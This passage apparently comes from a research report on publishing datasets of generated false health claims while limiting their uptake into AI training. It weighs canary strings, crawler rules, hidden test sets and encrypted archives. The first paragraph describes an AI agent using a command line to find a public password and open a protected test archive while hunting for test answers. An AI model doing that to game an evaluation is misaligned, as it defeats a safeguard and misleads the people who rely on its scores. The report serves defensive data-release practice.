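They designed this for people who want to keep tests clean and explicitly assume that nobody is trying to cheat, so it does nothing about deliberate misuse. It also dates from before AI agents routinely ran code. An agent that can read a web page and use a command line could find the password and open the archive. That seems unlikely when it is answering an ordinary question about a drug, and more likely when it is looking for the answers to a test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, treat any test set as compromised once an agent can reach it online.

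Marker strings, or canary strings, depend on AI developers' cooperation. The files of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, contain a unique string, and developers were asked to leave out any document containing it. Other benchmarks include similar strings. The record is discouraging. Jacovi and colleagues note that OpenAI found BIG-bench too compromised to use in evaluating GPT-4, and the LessWrong essay *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that GPT-4 had learned the string itself. Several later models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had also learned it.

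A model that can recite the string has trained on at least some text that the string should have excluded, though not necessarily on the tests themselves, because the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation. According to the essay, Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter by the string and removes benchmark material by other means. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini explained that Google looks for the benchmark questions themselves, which also catches copies that have lost the string. That may well be the better method for benchmarks. It is less useful for filtering out a set of false training claims, because a developer would have no reason to look for them unless someone had told the developer about them.

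Website owners can also publish rules asking crawlers to avoid certain pages, but crawlers can ignore them. Jacovi and colleagues mention this option in a footnote and give no figures on how often crawlers comply. Researchers who post files on somebody else's platform usually can't set these rules, and the rules don't apply to copies on other sites. They are worth adding where that's easy, but it would be unwise to rely on them without evidence that crawlers comply.

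### Less realistic claims, or fewer of them

Another approach is to make the text less harmful by inventing the people and places it describes. A claim about an invented politician or hospital can't mislead anyone about a real one. The made-up passages in SYNTHVERIFY are an example, and they still improved a verifier. But nothing on the web confirms or refutes such claims, so a system trained only on them gets no practice in finding sources or deciding which to trust.

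Results on invented material may not carry over fully to real falsehoods. Training on Kanaan and colleagues' fictional notices gave two models some protection against real-world attacks, but the protection was weaker when the researchers didn't first ask the model to rate the message's credibility. Few people who use an AI assistant will ask for a rating before each task. For one of the two models, the protection also varied from one training run to the next.

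Choosing harmless topics, as the MINT team did, has a more obvious drawback. A verifier doesn't learn from trivia questions how medical claims go wrong, so a group that wants to check medical claims needs medical examples.

Publishing a small sample gives other researchers realistic claims, but fewer of them. A random sample of 1,000 claims is enough to estimate how many labels are wrong, but probably too small to repeat an experiment that trained on 100,000. The sample has to be random because the examples researchers pick for a paper tend to be the ones that came out well.

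A hidden test set restricts access further. Its owners keep the claims or their labels on a server, other teams submit their systems or answers, and the server returns a score. Crawlers can't collect the claims if the owners keep them private, but hiding only the labels leaves the false claims exposed. This method can't replace training data, which people need on their own computers.

Hidden tests are expensive to maintain, and Jacovi and colleagues describe them as rarely used and often discontinued. Across five datasets with public leaderboards, they found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose developers had cited the dataset but used its public practice questions instead of submitting results.

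Hiding a test also protects less than one might expect. Angulo and colleagues describe five ways a test result can become misleading, and find that hiding the test prevents only one, the leak of the test items. For health claims, a more likely problem is that the model was trained on the published studies that researchers used to make the claims. Its score would then partly measure memory, even if nobody outside the team had seen the test.

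Seidlmayer and colleagues used a different compromise for their 2,603 health texts, 534 of which they class as disinformation. They couldn't legally or freely publish all of the text, so they released instructions for collecting it again from the original websites. This adds no new falsehoods to the web, but it works only as long as the original pages stay online. Generated claims have no original page, so the nearest equivalent is to publish the generator.

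### A worked decision for 10,000 false health claims

Suppose a university group has used an LLM with public weights to generate 10,000 false claims from medical abstracts. Each claim is one plain sentence, such as a statement that one drug reduces bleeding better than another, and comes with a label and the sentence from the abstract that contradicts it. The group has trained a verifier on these claims and now has to decide what to publish.

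The entries in the table are judgements based on the evidence above and in earlier sections. Nobody has tested the four options side by side.

| Option | Deliberate misuse | Unintended uptake | Ability to check results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release as plain text | Slight increase, since an LLM can write similar claims | Highest risk, especially for drugs that few web pages discuss | Best: others can audit the claims and retrain on them |
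| Code only | Slight increase, because the code can target any drug | Very low unless someone posts a new batch | Others can test the method but can't audit the original claims |
| Restricted access, by email | Smallest increase, though vetting is weak | Low until a user reposts the file | Good for those who get the file, and most may not |
| Encrypted archive with a public password | Same as full release | Low, but rises if users post plain copies or agents open archives | Same as full release, after one extra step |

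The main risk with this set of false claims is that they spread by accident. They would make poor propaganda, but a chatbot might repeat one in answer to an obscure question about drugs, and a patient might act on it. This is a reason not to release the set as plain text.

Checking matters too, perhaps more for medical claims than for film trivia. If some of the "false" claims are true, a verifier trained on them may learn to reject sound medical statements. Releasing only the code would keep outsiders from finding those errors. Restricted access would let them look in principle, but at the response rates reported by Gabelica and colleagues and in *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics*, between one and ten of 20 groups that emailed would get the file.

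On balance, the encrypted archive looks like the best choice. It barely hinders checking, removes most of the exposure to crawlers, and takes only a few minutes to set up. The group should turn off the preview, keep the contradicting sentence in the same field as the claim, and forbid plain-text copies in the licence. It could also publish the code, which adds little to what a person can do with an LLM and a short prompt. Adding a marker string takes no effort, so the group may as well include one.

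Deliberate misuse would count for more in this judgement if the claims were vivid posts telling parents to avoid a vaccine. A public password would then be a poor safeguard, and restricted access would make more sense, preferably through a data archive with paid staff rather than by emailing one researcher. If tests showed that search agents open archives protected by a public password while answering ordinary medical questions, the group could require people to register before getting the password.
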